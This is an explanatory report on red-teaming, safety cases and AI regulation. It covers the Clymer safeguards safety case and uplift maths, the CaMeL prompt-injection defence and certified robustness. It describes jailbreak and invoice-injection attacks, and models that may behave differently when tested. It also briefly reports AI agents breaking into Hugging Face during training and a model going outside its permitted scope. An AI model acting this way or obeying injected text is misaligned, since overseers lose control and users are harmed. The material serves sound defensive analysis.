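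The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signing the Code doesn't settle whether a provider complies with the Act, so the Commission will have to establish how much robustness is enough through its decisions in individual cases.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Violations of the Act carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Morrison Foerster's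 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on compliance with the Act's rules about safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without assessing how skilled the attackers were. The audit should still catch a developer that skipped the tests, and the Act includes rules on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

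### Turning hours of attack into an estimate of risk

The justification in a Model Report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to help an attacker, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards keep attackers from using them, and that argument needs evidence from red-teaming.

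*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical developer. It aims to show that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm, which the developer might measure in deaths per year. The argument relies on estimates of how long attackers need to evade the safeguards, how many would give up, and how much risk remains.

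Clymer and colleagues begin by limiting the threat to an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who needs more than two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. They assume that the assistant adds no significant risk by any other route. That assumption could fail if the attacker is a skilled team, or if the harm needs only a few answers from the assistant, a case for which they acknowledge their method is poorly suited.

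Experts then write a set of requests that a novice on this route would need answered, and red-teamers try to get the answers. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards, with partial credit for partly useful answers. The set of requests has to be representative, because if it leaves out an easier way to the same result, the measured times will be too long.

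The argument also assumes that the red-teamers are, on average, at least as capable, well equipped and motivated as the novices. Clymer and colleagues let the red-teamers attempt the requests in any order, learn the score of each submission and use any resource a novice could buy. Contractors earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and they hold no shares in the company because a shareholder might prefer that the model pass.

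The assumption fails if novices can use methods that the red team never found, such as one that an expert published. This is a realistic worry because outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers after bounty participants had failed.

Constantly banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt their search, so the developer lets them continue and adds the delay each ban would have caused. A second team estimates that delay by trying to get new accounts past identity checks. Since testers can't break the law, experts have to adjust the estimate for illegal methods. Their estimate could be far too high if attackers can buy stolen accounts cheaply.

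The developer combines the results into one smooth curve and extends it beyond the hours tested. A universal jailbreak would make this curve inaccurate, because once someone finds one, each further answer takes almost no effort. In the example, the developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it also patches them after every three answered requests. This extra patching is fair only if novices can't use more than three answers a day. Someone who collected all the answers on the first day and read them later would break that assumption.

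### From attackers' time to attempts deterred

The next step converts time into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r). Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice's chance of success, p, depends only on how far they have got:

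p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days.

On this assumption, safeguards delay a novice but don't reduce the chance of success for one who persists. They lower the risk only because some people give up. Experts therefore estimate how long novices would keep trying, and the developer calculates

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant at all. The difference is called uplift, and the capability-gain score in the Jailbreak Rating Framework applies a similar comparison to a single jailbreak.

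In a simplified example with invented numbers, novices make ten attempts a year, and those who persist to the end have a 10% chance of success.

| | Days needed to finish | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 10% | 0.10 |

The safeguards add 90 days, so one novice in ten finishes instead of four in ten. The assistant raises the expected number of successes per year by 0.08 with the safeguards and by 0.38 without them.

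Now suppose that 25% of novices, instead of 10%, would keep going for 150 days. The added risk nearly triples, from 0.08 to 0.23, although the red-team results haven't changed. A red team can measure how long an attack takes, but not how long would-be attackers are prepared to work. The final estimate may therefore depend more on the assumption about attackers' persistence than on the red team's measurements.

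Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions for this step and admit that some are false. They argue that a developer can make each one cautious, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year stays fixed, which would fail if a capable assistant encouraged more people to try. Another is that attempts are independent, which would fail if novices shared a jailbreak. A third is that the assistant affects risk only through time. That assumption would be weaker if the assistant let a novice do something they could not have done alone in any amount of time.

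The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does after release. Clymer and colleagues judged in 2025 that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That is harder to assume now that GPT-6 Astra often mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. But a model that recognised a test would also need a motive to help attackers after release, and Clymer and colleagues think it is unlikely to have one.

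### Monitoring after release

A test before release can't show what a much larger group of attackers will find later. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working, pays for reported jailbreaks, and watches the internet and black markets for new ones. The developer updates the risk estimate with each finding. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

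Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether a month is soon enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example settings, the risk still takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to finish. In the invented example above, someone who started on the day the safeguards failed would need 60 days.

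The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, but news coverage could easily attract them. The developer also has to know about the jailbreak to respond, and a group that kept one secret could use it for months before the company found out. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, responding quickly is probably a smaller problem than detecting the jailbreak, since Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter. Clymer and colleagues' argument doesn't cover open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

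The paper describes its uplift calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Choosing cautious values for every input doesn't fully solve this problem, because a developer that always assumes the worst will raise false alarms and restrict useful products. An explicit calculation is still more useful than a bare statement that testers spent thousands of hours without success, because a critic can say which number seems wrong and work out how much it matters.

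### Safety cases for training

This safety case covers an assistant that can't cause large-scale harm by itself. It doesn't cover a model that does damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

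OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the incident. Its August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it first wanted to use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*, and adopted the term "safety cases" in a September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

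Jailbreak tests would add little to a safety case for training a model, because failing to get a forbidden answer doesn't show whether the model could escape from its training environment. The developer would need to test the containment directly, including with the model itself as the attacker, and show that monitors would detect an escape in time to stop it. Evidence from smaller training runs supports the safety of a larger one only if the larger model behaves similarly, which is doubtful when the larger run is meant to produce new abilities.

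### Guarantees that don't depend on failed attacks

Some safety arguments rest on a system's design rather than on failed attacks. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits what untrusted text can do even if it fools a model completely.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and makes the payment. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks whether the rules allow that action to use data from those sources.

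An attacker who hides instructions in the invoice can't add a step that forwards the user's inbox, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. If the rules allow payments only to accounts on the company's own list, the attacker also can't redirect the money. The attacker may still be able to change the amount, because the program reads it from the invoice. CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't choose the agent's actions and that data flows only where the rules permit, but not that the data is true.

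These guarantees hold however clever the hidden text is, because CaMeL treats the language model as a black box (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025) and checks actions outside the model. But they depend on correct rules and on software that enforces them correctly. CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features of that language make it difficult to prove how information will flow. It recommends a simpler language built for security. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

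An agent that has to settle its plan before reading anything is less useful. It struggles with a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the list determines the steps. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL usually reduced task completion more than any other defence. A bank might accept that reduction for payments, but a user who wants help with a messy inbox might not.

Certified robustness is a different kind of guarantee for image classifiers. It is a proof that no change to a given image within a stated limit, such as altering each pixel by a tiny amount, can change the classifier's label. The proof holds however much computing power an attacker has. If a developer can prove this for 60% of the test images, and the classifier labels all of those correctly, its accuracy against such changes is at least 60%. If an attack within the same limit leaves 75% of the test images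 correctly labelled, the accuracy is at most 75%. A better attack could lower the 75% figure, but not below 60%.

A proof of robustness applies only to a stated class of changes to the input. Rotating a picture or putting a sticker on the object may fall outside that class. A useful class is even harder to define for language, since someone can reword a harmful request by replacing every word. In a safety case, a proof can replace the assumption that future attackers will do no better than past ones, but the developer still has to argue that real attackers will use only changes within the class.

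### Whether mandatory red-teaming becomes a formality

Most developers have no such proof and will rely on red-teaming to meet their legal duties. Feffer and colleagues warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little. They found that public and private accounts of red-teaming left basic questions open, including what role it could play in regulation.

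If the law only requires a developer to document a red-team test, the developer has little reason to hire its toughest critics. It could give friendly testers a few days with the model, fix whatever they find, and file the report. Majumdar and colleagues write that current red-teaming concentrates on technical flaws in models, and that it is only a small part of the tools developers should use. A company could pass a thorough jailbreak test and still have no plan for people who misuse the product in ways its testers never considered.

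Feffer and colleagues proposed a bank of questions to guide those who plan and report a red-team test. They did not conclude that developers should stop red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledged the scepticism about red-teaming, and answered it with their experience of testing more than 100 Microsoft products. They attacked whole systems to find problems that tests of the model alone would miss. Their experience is good evidence that red-teaming can be useful, but weaker evidence about mandatory testing, because Microsoft's team was looking for flaws that the company wanted to fix.

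A better reply to the objection is that the law can require more than a test. Under the Code, a provider may not release a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable, and must say in advance what would undermine its justification. It must also give independent evaluators free access after release, in most cases to a version with the fewest safeguards as well, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules make it harder to hide a weak test, but they are less effective against a provider whose criteria were too lenient from the start.

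How well the reports are checked then depends largely on the expertise of the people reading them. The chairs who drafted the Code endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and wanted it to recruit technical experts as actively as the UK AI Security Institute does. An office with that expertise could ask for more samples, notice when a test used a weak attacker, and question a lenient threshold. Without it, the office might check little more than whether each section of the report is present.

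A fixed minimum, such as FAR.AI's standard for stopping known jailbreak techniques, would take less judgement to enforce and would give regulators a test that a developer can clearly fail, though someone would have to keep updating it as attacks changed. Voluntary tests have already changed some decisions, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model went outside its permitted scope. A legal duty matters most for developers that would otherwise release such a model, but they are also the most likely to treat the test as a formality.
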